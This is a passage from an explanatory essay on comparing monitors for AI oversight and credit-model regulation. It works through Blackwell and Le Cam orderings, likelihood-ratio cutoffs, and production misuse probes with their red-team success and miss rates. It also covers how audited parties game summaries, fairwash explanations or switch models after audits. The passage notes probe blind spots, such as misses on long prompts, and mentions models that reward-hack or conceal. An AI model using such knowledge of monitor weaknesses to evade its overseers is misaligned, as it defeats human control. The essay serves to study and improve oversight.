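As t approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and larger values of t give more weight to rare, strong evidence. Leaving aside cases where the two reports' strongest signals are equally strong, one report dominates the other in large samples if and only if all its Rényi divergences are higher, in both directions.

For three or more states, they found similar conditions that a dominant report must meet, and they conjectured that meeting them was also enough. Liu's reports P and Q meet all the conditions, but P doesn't dominate Q at any number of readings, so the conjecture is false. *All you need is log* (2026) had already refuted it with three states, using a pair of reports in which one dominates the other at two readings but not at any odd number.

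The failure depends on an exact tie between the two monitors' highest-scoring signals. The score measures how strongly a signal favours honesty over both deviations together, and its maximum for each monitor is 1/0.64, or 25/16. In *Matrix majorization in large samples*, Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023) had proved a version of the conjecture that rules out such ties, but they wrote that they didn't know whether any pair of reports fell into the gap between their version and the original. P and Q are such a pair. P never dominates Q, however many readings there are, but the 2023 proof also implies that it would with enough readings if Q's signal were pure noise on even a tiny fraction of them.

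The result is much more robust to noise when the overseer gets only a single reading. Replacing a share ε of Q's signals with fair coin flips shrinks Q's lead in the audit problem from 2/45 to (1 − ε) × 2/45, which stays positive unless every signal is replaced. The problem therefore matters for an overseer who gets one look at a model, but mostly not for one who can collect thousands of independent readings.

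Ties also matter when the overseer decides as she goes how many readings to take. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) studies this case through pairwise KL divergences and constructs two reports with the same divergences for every pair that includes one particular state. The reports aren't equally useful, because they differ in how often evidence against the other two states arrives together.

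### Diagnoses that compete for the same signals

Liu's second example concerns monitors that name a fault. A system is healthy, has fault 1 or has fault 2. If it has a fault, the monitor names the fault correctly with a fixed probability and returns a random message the rest of the time. If the system is healthy, the message is always random. A random message is "healthy" 10% of the time, "fault 1" 45% and "fault 2" 45%.

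The strong monitor recognises fault 1 with probability 0.4 and fault 2 with probability 0.8. The weak monitor recognises them with probabilities 0.39 and 0.1. Because the weak monitor is worse at diagnosing each fault, one would expect that adding noise to the strong monitor's output could imitate it.

To imitate the weak monitor on fault 1, the recipe has to keep 97.5% of "fault 1" messages (0.39/0.4) and replace the rest with random messages. For fault 2, it has to keep only 12.5% of messages (0.1/0.8) and replace the other 87.5%. In a healthy system, "fault 1" should appear 45% of the time. The original "fault 1" messages supply 44.4 percentage points, and the replaced "fault 2" messages add another 17.7, because 45% of random messages are "fault 1". The total is 62.1%, which is 1.38 times what the weak monitor's table allows. Liu's general condition is that this ratio must not exceed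 1. Either diagnosis could be weakened this way on its own, but weakening both produces too many "fault 1" messages.

Blackwell's theorem then implies that the weak monitor is better for some decision. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and shutting the system down gains 2 under fault 1, gains 1 under fault 2 and loses 3.2 if the system is healthy. Leaving it running gains 0. With the strong monitor, the overseer should never shut the system down. A "fault 1" message makes fault 1 more likely, but it also nearly rules out fault 2, because the monitor would probably have reported fault 2 if it were present. With the weak monitor, a "fault 1" message leaves fault 2 almost as likely as before, so shutting down is worthwhile and her average gain is about 0.1. A developer who improves a monitor's detection rate for every fault on a list can therefore make it worse for deciding whether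 there is any fault.

### How much is lost at worst

Many pairs of monitoring systems have no ranking under Blackwell's order. A strictly weaker order would rank more pairs, but *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that, for people who update by Bayes' rule, no such order has a pair of equivalent descriptions like the payoffs and garblings in Blackwell's theorem.

The statistician Lucien Le Cam took a different approach, which *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) introduces. Instead of asking whether report A can reproduce report B, he asked how close it can come. The deficiency of A relative to B is

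δ(A, B) = min_γ max_θ ½ Σₘ′ | Σₘ γ(m′ | m) · A(m | θ) − B(m′ | θ) |,

where A(m | θ) is the probability of message m in state θ. For each recipe γ, one finds the state in which the imitation of B is worst, and then one chooses the recipe that makes this worst error as small as possible. The deficiency is zero exactly when B is a garbling of A. When the numbers of states and messages are finite, a computer can find it by linear programming, as van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, explains.

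The deficiency δ(A, B) also limits how much an overseer can lose by using A instead of B. She can run the best recipe on A and then follow the rule she would have used with B. In every state, the probabilities of her actions are off by at most δ, so if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she loses at most δ. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, proves that this bound is exact, meaning that δ(A, B) is the largest advantage B has over A in any decision with payoffs in that range, whatever the prior.

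For one reading, the deficiency of P relative to Q is 1/30. The best way to imitate Q using P is to report "low" for 81% of P's "low" signals and 26% of its "high" signals, which misses each of Q's three rates by 1/30. Using P instead of Q lowers the overseer's expected score by the full 1/30 if honesty has probability 1/2, each deviation has probability 1/4, and the right action scores 1 and the wrong one 0. The deficiency of Q relative to P is about 0.15, and the loss is largest when the decision depends on which deviation is present. So P is the safer choice if she has to choose a monitor before she knows what she will use it for, even though the Blackwell order does not rank the two.

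The deficiency goes to zero as the overseer gets more readings from P. Given 100 readings, she can guess "honest" if she sees between 35 and 65 "high" signals, "reward hacking" if she sees more, and "concealment" if she sees fewer. She is wrong less than 0.2% of the time in every state. She could then simulate Q's signals for the state she guessed, so Q's advantage over P is below 0.002 in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. All of this assumes the readings are independent.

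A small deficiency guarantees a small loss only if the stakes are limited, because the bound on the loss grows with the range of payoffs. In the example of deploying, restricting or retraining a model, the payoffs for a broadly flawed model span 100 points, so a deficiency of 1/30 would allow a loss of up to 3.3 points. That is about half of what seeing the full internals was worth to that overseer.

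An overseer doesn't have to accept this loss if she can wait to choose a monitor until she knows which decision she faces. If she has access to both monitors but can consult only one, she can pick P for some decisions and Q for others. Wang shows that such a collection of sources is at least as good as a single all-purpose source for every decision if and only if some fixed lottery over the collection's members, with the chosen member disclosed, ranks above the all-purpose source in the Blackwell order.

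## Blocking a single request from one internal score

With three possible states, one monitor can be better than another at telling any two of them apart and still be worse for some decision. Many everyday decisions about a deployed model involve only two states. For example, a user's request is either benign or harmful, and the overseer must allow it or block it. In practice, she sets a rule in advance and software applies it. The model's activations on one request can include millions of numbers, but the right single number computed from them is enough for this decision.

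### The likelihood ratio

Let m stand for everything the overseer can observe about a request. The likelihood ratio of m is

L(m) = P(m | harmful) / P(m | benign).

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing m are

P(harmful | m) / P(benign | m) = L(m) × P(harmful) / P(benign).

The observation m enters the right-hand side only through L(m), so the overseer assigns the same probability of harm to any two requests with the same ratio. As Blackwell showed, she needs only that probability for a decision that depends only on whether the request is harmful. L is therefore sufficient for every such decision, however many actions she can choose from. Overseers with different priors can use the same L, because L doesn't depend on the prior.

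Blocking is better than allowing when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false block, which happens when

L(m) > [P(benign) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a false block / cost of a miss].

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, the cutoff is 999/100, or about 10. A request at the cutoff has only a 1% probability of being harmful, so the best rule blocks many requests that are almost certainly benign. If the relative harm of the two errors or the share of harmful requests changes, the overseer moves the cutoff and keeps using the same score.

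### Comparing scores by their error rates

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful requests a rule catches against the share of benign requests it blocks (the false-alarm rate), as the cutoff on the score falls from high to low. No rule catches more harmful requests at a given false-alarm rate than a cutoff on L, because that cutoff first blocks the requests that give the most detection per false alarm. The slope of the curve at any point is the value of L at that cutoff. The overseer can reach any point on the straight line between two points on the curve by choosing at random between their cutoffs with the right probabilities, so the slope of her best achievable curve never increases as the false-alarm rate rises.

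For two states, Blackwell's 1953 result means that report A ranks above report B exactly when A's best achievable curve is nowhere lower than B's. If B's curve is higher somewhere, some relative weighting of the two kinds of error makes that part of the curve the best place to operate, and B gives better results there. If A's curve is nowhere lower, A can match or improve on any pair of error rates that B offers, so A is at least as good for every choice between two actions.

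The two-action result extends to choices among more actions. The best expected payoff, plotted against the probability of harm, is a curve made of straight segments that bends upwards wherever the best action changes. Any such curve is the sum of a straight line and curves with one bend each, and each one-bend curve is the payoff of a two-action decision. If A does at least as well in each of those decisions, it does at least as well in the original one. With three states the plot is a surface, which can't always be split this way.

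When two screens' curves cross, neither screen is better for every decision. Suppose a broad screen correctly classifies 75% of harmful requests and 75% of benign ones, while a strict screen catches half of the harmful requests and never blocks a benign one. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the strict screen is better when a miss is less than 999 times as bad as a false block, and the broad screen is better between 999 and 2,997 times. Above 2,997, the overseer should block everything, whatever either screen shows. At the ratio of 100 used above, the broad screen doesn't help her, because its flag only triples the odds of harm and she needs a tenfold increase to justify blocking.

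Researchers often summarise a score's ROC curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. This area is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including ones that would make a service unusable, so a score with a larger area can be the worse choice for someone who must keep false alarms rare.

### The informativeness gap

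Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the informativeness gap of predictor A over predictor B as the largest payoff advantage that A gives, in any decision, to a user who takes every prediction at face value. To keep the stakes comparable, they consider only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two states.

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the requests to which it gives a 30% probability of harm are in fact harmful. For calibrated predictors, the gap of A over B is zero exactly when B ranks above A or level with it in the Blackwell order. In general it equals

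2 × maxₜ [ S_A(t) − S_B(t) ],  where S(t) = E[ max(t − p, 0) ]

and p is the predicted probability. S(t) is the average amount by which the predictions fall short of t.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful. The broad screen then gives a probability of harm of 1/4 for half of requests and 3/4 for the other half. The strict screen gives 1 for a quarter of requests and 1/3 for the rest. The broad screen's largest lead over the strict one is 1/12, which occurs when the overseer wants to block any request with more than a 1/3 probability of harm (t = 1/3). The strict screen's largest lead is 1/8, which occurs when she wants to block only requests with more than a 3/4 probability (t = 3/4).

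The deficiency in the previous section also measures a worst-case loss, but it allows for any prior and assumes that the overseer interprets the messages correctly. The informativeness gap takes the base rate as given and also covers predictors that are not calibrated. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing new. Feng and colleagues describe a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who is at least as useful as this one in every decision. A developer can estimate the gap from predictions and outcomes, without looking inside either predictor.

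### Probes in production

Nobody can calculate L exactly for a real request, so developers train probes to approximate it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Several developers have since built probes for live traffic.

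Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe takes activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and scores short stretches of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The highest-scoring stretch determines the result. To set the cutoff, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. The example above implies the same ratio, with a weight of 999 on false alarms and 100 on misses. They compared the probe with Gemini models that read the text of the request and follow a written instruction to classify it:

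| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short requests blocked | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Benign security questions blocked | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Automated red-team attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google DeepMind drew on these results when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

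In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's probe, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its score is a weighted sum of activations from every layer of the guarded Claude model, smoothed over neighbouring tokens and updated as the model writes its answer. They set the cutoff so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a text classifier they fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs about 8 billion.

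A probe on the model's activations saves computation because the model has already done the demanding work of interpreting the request, which a separate classifier has to repeat. The model computes the activations from the text, so they can lose information about whether the request is harmful but can't add any, and an ideal reader of the text would never need them.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the original activations help with a related task, detecting whether a model changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors used the model's original run, and others used a replay of the transcript with different wording, formatting or instructions. The original run raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best replay, though it helped more when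 rewording the input changed the model's behaviour. These monitors were judging the model's own behaviour, so the original computations probably matter even less for judging a user's request.

A newer probe beats large text classifiers on some tests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the company's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers divided conversations into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label more than a million of them for training. With cutoffs intended to flag 5% of benign conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that reads the text, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional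 graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%.

The probe also flagged more of the benign chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. Under the example's assumptions, blocking on a flag is better than allowing everything only if the detection rate is about ten times the false-alarm rate, and the probe's detection rate of 93.1% is only 8.6 times its false-alarm rate. That favors a stricter cutoff, at which the probe catches 65.0% of harmful chunks and flags 1.6% of benign ones. But nearly all the false alarms at the looser cutoff came from conversations that also contained harmful chunks, and many of those supposedly benign chunks looked harmful when the researchers inspected them. In wholly benign conversations, the looser cutoff looks very good, because the probe flagged only 0.8% of chunks. The choice of cutoff therefore depends on how much it matters if the system blocks a harmless reply to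 someone who is also asking for help with an attack.

The curves for the probe and Kimi K3 appear to cross on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues report a larger total area under the curve for the probe (0.962 against 0.948), but a smaller area at false-alarm rates below 10%, where the difference is within the sampling error. At the stricter of the two published cutoffs, and with the example's harm values, the expected harm per 1,000 requests would equal that of about 52 false blocks with the probe and 44 with Kimi K3, compared with 100 if the overseer allowed everything. If a miss did 2,000 times as much harm as a false block, she would do better with the probe at its looser cutoff.

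### Paying for a second check

An overseer can run a low-compute score on every request and use the result to decide which requests to also send to a classifier that needs more compute. This is a value-of-information calculation, repeated for each request.

Suppose the second check catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of benign ones, whatever the first score was. Running it costs a tenth as much as a false block. If p is the probability of harm after the first score, the expected costs, measured in false blocks, are:

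- allow: 100p
- block: 1 − p
- check, then follow the result: 10p + 0.01(1 − p) + 0.1

Checking gives the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.12% and 8.1%, or a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 88. She should allow the request unchecked below that range and block it unchecked above it. The check helps most at the old cutoff of 10, where the expected loss is 0.21 with checking and 0.99 with either allowing or blocking unchecked. For a request that is very probably benign, the harm from the second check's false blocks would outweigh its benefit, even if running the check added no loss of its own.

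Google DeepMind's system sets two cutoffs on the probe's score and has a Gemini model judge the requests that fall between them. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. The combination could also achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. To find good cutoffs for a given budget, they start by sending every request to Gemini, then return requests to the probe, working inwards from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error for each Gemini call saved.

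Sending Gemini more requests than at the best setting increased the error. In this design, Gemini's verdict replaces the probe's score, so each additional referral discards what the probe found. The extra information wouldn't hurt an overseer who combined it properly with what she already had.

In Anthropic's system, the probe can't block a request by itself. It refers suspicious exchanges to a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the system then blocks based on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. If the two classifiers' errors were independent in each state, their likelihood ratios would multiply and the logarithms of the ratios would add, so a nearly equal average of scores on a logarithmic scale is a sensible approximation to the combined ratio. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a text classifier ranked attacks less similarly than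 two text classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination outperformed either classifier alone.

The system ran on live traffic for a month with blocking turned off. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single text classifier that checks everything. An earlier two-stage version used a small text classifier for the first stage, which took about 77% of the total computation. Most of the further saving therefore came from replacing that classifier with the probe, which needs almost no computation. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

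### Where one number is not enough

A bare flag is not enough once there is a third possible response, such as asking the user to verify their identity, just as a one-bit report was not enough when the overseer could also restrict a model. The ratio is enough for any number of responses, but only if no more than two states matter.

Google DeepMind weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a benign security question, which suggests that an overseer should distinguish three states: attack, benign security question and ordinary request. Suppose that blocking an ordinary request does 1 unit of harm, blocking a security question does 1/25 and missing an attack does 5. Two requests each have a 10% probability of being an attack. If they aren't attacks, the first is a security question and the second is ordinary coding. The overseer should block the first, because blocking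 it does 0.036 units of harm on average and allowing it does 0.5. She should allow the second, because blocking it does 0.9 and allowing it does 0.5. The probability of an attack is the same for both, so she can't decide from it alone. She needs two ratios to compare the three states, unless someone who knows how she weighs each error combines them into one score.

A score can also be accurate for a related decision but not for the one the overseer has to make. Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe in two ways, with a label for each chunk and with a single label for each conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at identifying harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at identifying harmful requests (0.641 against 0.900). That probe would suit an overseer who reviews accounts,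 but not one who must stop a particular answer.

Poor calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. A likelihood ratio of 10 then produces a score of 0.91, but if only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the probability of harm is 1%. If an overseer knows she should block requests above a 1% probability of harm, and reads the scores as probabilities, she will block every request with a likelihood ratio above 0.01, when the right cutoff is 10. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that recalibration undoes a distortion that affects all scores in the same way. Recalibration can't undo a distortion that differs between kinds of traffic the score doesn't distinguish.

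If harmful requests become ten times as common but otherwise look the same, the ratios stay correct and the overseer only has to lower her cutoff from 10 to about 1. If the requests themselves change, the old ratios may be wrong. With one fixed cutoff, the Iris probe flagged 0.6% of benign coding sessions in one outside dataset, 2.5% of benign conversations in Reflection AI's synthetic data and 6.9% in its deployment data. A simple probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks in very long ones. Another probe, trained on long prompts, missed about 1% but took 22 times the resources to train, while a redesigned probe trained only on short prompts missed 3%. The overseer can't detect such a failure from the scores alone, so she needs labelled examples from the new traffic.

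## A lending regulator who sees a short summary of a credit model

A probe's error rates stop being reliable once a developer trains a model against the probe. In credit scoring, the lender knows from the start what the regulator will check. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) study a lender who builds a complex credit score and a regulator whose goals for the score differ from his. The regulator can see only a short summary of the score, because it has too many parameters to describe in full or the lender keeps it secret. She decides whether to allow complex scores and, if so, what the summary must cover. The lender then builds his score to fit her rules.

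### What the regulator controls

The score f(x) predicts whether an applicant with characteristics x will repay. The lender wants to minimise the average squared error, so without regulation he would use his best prediction, f_L(x). The regulator prefers a different score, f_R(x). She may want smaller differences between ethnic groups, or more caution about people who would default in a recession. Her loss is the average squared distance between the score in use and f_R.

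The summary is a linear regression, or linear projection, of the scores on a few variables, such as past defaults and credit limits. It gives the weighted sum of those variables that comes closest to the score. The regulator sees the weights and can require particular values. She can calculate the weights from the scores and the applicants' files, so black-box access is enough. But she has no way to understand the part of the score that the summary leaves out.

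Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender responds by changing only the part of the score that the summary covers:

f(x) = β_R · x_S + [ f_L(x) − β_L · x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the reported variables, β_L for their weights in the lender's preferred score and β_R for the weights the regulator requires. The term in brackets is the part the regulator doesn't see, and her demands don't affect it. Average squared error is the sum of an error in the reported part and an error in the remainder, so the lender still wants to minimize the second whatever she requires of the first.

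### Why the fullest summary can be the wrong one

There are two ways to choose the reported variables. An agnostic summary uses the variables that explain the most variation in the score, which is roughly what many standard explanation tools are designed to do. A targeted summary uses the variables that best explain the difference between f_L and f_R.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. A lender knows whether each applicant has defaulted before and whether she has a home-equity line of credit, which lets her borrow against her house. Half of all applicants have defaulted, half have a credit line, and the two facts are independent. The regulator is considering a recession, when people with such credit lines are riskier than usual. The scores are predicted chances of repayment, in per cent.

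| Applicant | Lender's score | Regulator's preferred score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No past default, credit line | 97 | 92 |
| No past default, no credit line | 83 | 88 |
| Past default, credit line | 69 | 64 |
| Past default, no credit line | 71 | 76 |

Suppose the summary can cover only one variable. Past default explains 80% of the variation in the lender's scores and the credit line explains 7%, so the agnostic summary covers past default. It shows an average score of 90 for people who have never defaulted and 70 for people who have. Those are the averages the regulator wants, so she sees nothing to correct. But every score is 5 points away from the one she prefers, and her loss is 25, the same as with no summary.

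The targeted summary shows an average score of 83 for people with a credit line and 77 for people without one, while she wants 78 and 82. If she requires those averages, the lender subtracts 5 points from every score in the first group and adds 5 to every score in the second, which produces the right-hand column of the table. A summary that keeps 7% of the variation is therefore enough for her decision, while one that keeps 80% is no use for it. The reverse would be true if she and the lender had disagreed about past defaults instead.

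*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives an even simpler example with three lending policies: risky, conservative and imprecise. The lender always prefers the risky policy. The regulator prefers the conservative one if the training data show that a downturn is certain, and neither wants the imprecise one. If the risky and conservative policies behave alike overall, a summary of overall behaviour may not distinguish them, so the regulator can't tell which to forbid. A summary that shows only whether the policy is risky is enough, because once she forbids the risky policy, the lender chooses the conservative policy over the imprecise one to earn more. The summary can leave out the difference between two policies when the lender's own interest already leads him to choose the one the regulator prefers.

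### When a ban on complex models is better

If the regulator bans complex scores, the lender may use only a weighted sum of a few variables, and she can set every weight. She loses whatever part of her own preferred score those variables can't express. If she allows complex scores and regulates the summary, she loses whatever part of the disagreement the summary can't express. The main theorem in *Unpacking the Black Box* compares these losses. Allowing complex scores is better for her if and only if

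min_β E[ (f_L − f_R − β · x_S)² ] < min_β E[ (f_R − β · x_T)² ],

where x_T stands for the variables in the simple score.

In the example, the best simple score with one variable gives 90 to everyone who has never defaulted and 70 to everyone else, for a loss of 20. Complex scores have a loss of 0 with the targeted summary and 25 with the agnostic one. A regulator who considered only the agnostic summary would be right to ban complex scores, but she would miss the much better policy of allowing them with the targeted summary.

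The theorem assumes squared-error losses, a linear summary, a lender who can use any score, and a regulator who knows how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment. Under those assumptions, the best variables to report are those that make the left-hand side smallest. The targeted summary consists of these variables.

This reasoning applies when two parties want different predictions for the same people. If they agree on the predictions but serve different people, a ban only does harm. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model from a vendor whose patients are older on average. A flexible model can fit each kind of patient as well as the data allow, so the hospital and the vendor want the same model, provided the vendor's data include every kind of patient the hospital treats. A simple model has to sacrifice accuracy on some patients for accuracy on others, and the vendor would give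 more weight to older patients than the hospital would.

A ban makes more sense when the disagreement is large and no short list of variables captures it, or when simple models predict almost as well as complex ones. Gillis and colleagues add that a regulator gets less from inspecting a trained model if she can't observe what the developer learned in training and has little idea of it beforehand. They note that fears of existential risk from AI often rest on some combination of these conditions.

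### The test on credit-card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. On four-fifths of the files, they trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict default within two years from 518 variables. Each summary covered five variables. They then compared policies on the remaining files, assuming that the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

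The first regulator dislikes gaps in average score between the ethnic majority and minorities. The score can't use ethnicity directly. The gaps below are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours the majority.

| Score | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average score | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
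| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender sets the weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator sets the weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, regulator's ideal | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but the detailed results show the gap falling *to* 1.0 point if the regulator sets the weights and to 1.8 points if the lender does. Simple scores therefore do nearly as well on approvals as complex ones with the agnostic summary. They are less accurate, with an error 18% to 22% above that of the unconstrained score, compared with 10% for the targeted summary.

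Most of the benefit comes from having any summary at all. The figures in the table imply that the regulator gives the gap in average score a weight of about 0.31 relative to squared error. With that weight, the agnostic summary takes her 57% of the way from the lender's free choice to her ideal, and the targeted summary takes her 66%. The agnostic summary does much better here than in the invented example because the variables that predict default also partly predict ethnicity. The agnostic summary mostly covers histories of missed payments. The targeted summary adds signs of access to credit, such as card limits and whether people pay off their balance each month.

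The loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks, because the complex score under the targeted summary has a mean squared error of 0.1031, the same as a commercial credit score used alone on the same data. A plain linear regression on all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, so most of the complex score's advantage comes from using hundreds of variables instead of five.

The second regulator cares only about how well the score predicts default in a recession, while the lender gives recessions a weight of 20%. To create a conflict, Blattner and colleagues assumed that a group of people whose card applications had recently failed would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. The error in a recession was 0.178 with no constraint, 0.175 with the regulator's preferred simple score, 0.156 with either summary, and 0.151 with her ideal complex score. Targeting the summary made almost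 no difference because the variables that predict default in general also identify this group. The targeted summary also had little effect on lending. In a recession, the lender would approve 64.8% of the people who went on to default with no constraint, and 63.5% with the targeted summary.

Blattner and colleagues describe complex scores with a summary as better for both the regulator and the lender. In the recession case, whether the lender benefits depends on who would set the weights in a simple score. If good times and recessions are weighted as the lender weights them, his error is 0.131 with the targeted summary, 0.142 with the regulator's simple score, and 0.123 with his own simple score. A lender who expects to set the weights would therefore prefer the ban on complex scores.

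### What the regulator has to know

To design a targeted summary, the regulator must know where her aims and the lender's diverge. This is fairly easy for the first regulator. Blattner and colleagues prove that her summary should report the variables that best predict who belongs to the majority group. She can then run two ordinary regressions on those variables, one of repayment and one of group membership, to work out which weights to require, without building a complex model herself. She does need data on both repayment and group membership, and the study had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses.

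If she is unsure how the data are distributed, she can choose the variables that do best on average over the distributions she considers likely, but that doesn't help with a conflict she hasn't thought of. In the example with four kinds of applicant, a regulator who wrongly suspected a disagreement about past defaults would ask for averages by past default, find them perfect and approve the score.

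Her aims can also change. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), an April 2026 rule means the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer uses disparate impact, statistical evidence of unequal outcomes, to identify discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A summary designed to detect unequal outcomes would no longer serve the agency's aims under that law, but a fuller record of the scores could serve later aims.

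### How a lender can adapt

In the model, the lender knows which variables the summary covers but does not adjust the unreported part of his score, because he cares only about accuracy. Suppose instead that he earns a fee on every loan and approves anyone with a score of at least 75. The regulator has made him lower the average score for people with a credit line to 78. If he wanted accuracy, he would give 92 to those without past defaults and 64 to those with them. He can give them 80 and 76 instead, which leaves the average and the summary unchanged but means that the people with past defaults also get loans. Blattner and colleagues expect their results to hold roughly for rules about yes-or-no decisions, but their proof covers only a lender who minimises squared error.

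One proposal is to combine the summary with fines once the results of lending are known. Fines alone work less well because a lender's loans may go bad through bad luck. Gillis and colleagues propose inspecting the lending policy only after a bad outcome. In their example, the threat of inspection and a heavy penalty is enough to make the lender choose the policy the regulator wants, and the regulator has to inspect only a quarter of the time.

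A lender who chooses the explanation himself can mislead more easily. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that when several explanations of a decision are valid, he can pick the most flattering. He can also exploit LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation tools that test a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look unlike any real applicant. A model can discriminate against real applicants but not the artificial ones, and the tools then produce explanations that look fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that such "fairwashing" is possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and doesn't inspect the model directly. The regulator in the lending study avoids both problems because she picks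 the variables herself and runs the regression on real applicants.

She still has to make sure that the lender uses the score she checked. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a company can change after an audit if it only has to keep the decisions the auditor checked. Let N be the number of decisions that would widen the gap between two groups if reversed, B the number the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. The company can then widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s. Suppose a company approves 60% of one group of 500 applicants and 50% of another group of 500. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 people it rejected in the first group and rejecting the 250 it approved in the second, so N is 450. Even if the auditor checks 100 of those 450 decisions, the company can reverse the other 350 and raise the gap in approval rates from 10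 points to 80.

The calculation assumes a model flexible enough to memorise any pattern of decisions. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the company had less room to make such a switch than the calculation implies, and larger audits reduced that room but didn't eliminate it. A regulator who recalculates her summary from the scores the lender actually uses would notice the switch if it changed the reported weights.

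Another defence is to keep part of the check secret. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work in which an auditor's private knowledge of what to expect could limit manipulation under certain conditions, while relying on public knowledge left the audit vulnerable. But a regulator who wants a lender to match particular weights has to reveal those weights. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board proposed to publish the models behind its tests. Barr (2025), one of its governors, dissented in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, arguing that disclosure would weaken the tests, partly because of "the potential for gaming by banks". The Federal Reserve (2026) later voted to keep the existing capital requirements until 2027, when it can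 base new ones on models that reflect public comments.

### When audits make models harder to explain

So far, the quality of the summary has not depended on the lender. In practice, the builder of a model also influences how easy it is to explain. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, treat this as a choice. A firm picks a level of explainability x and a probability p that its algorithm obeys the rules, and it tries to minimise

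C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F.

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it naturally is. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance, which falls as x rises because the firm can find its own faults more easily. The last term is the expected fine. The firm pays F if the algorithm breaks the rules, the regulator audits it (with probability m) and the audit detects the problem (with probability η(x)).

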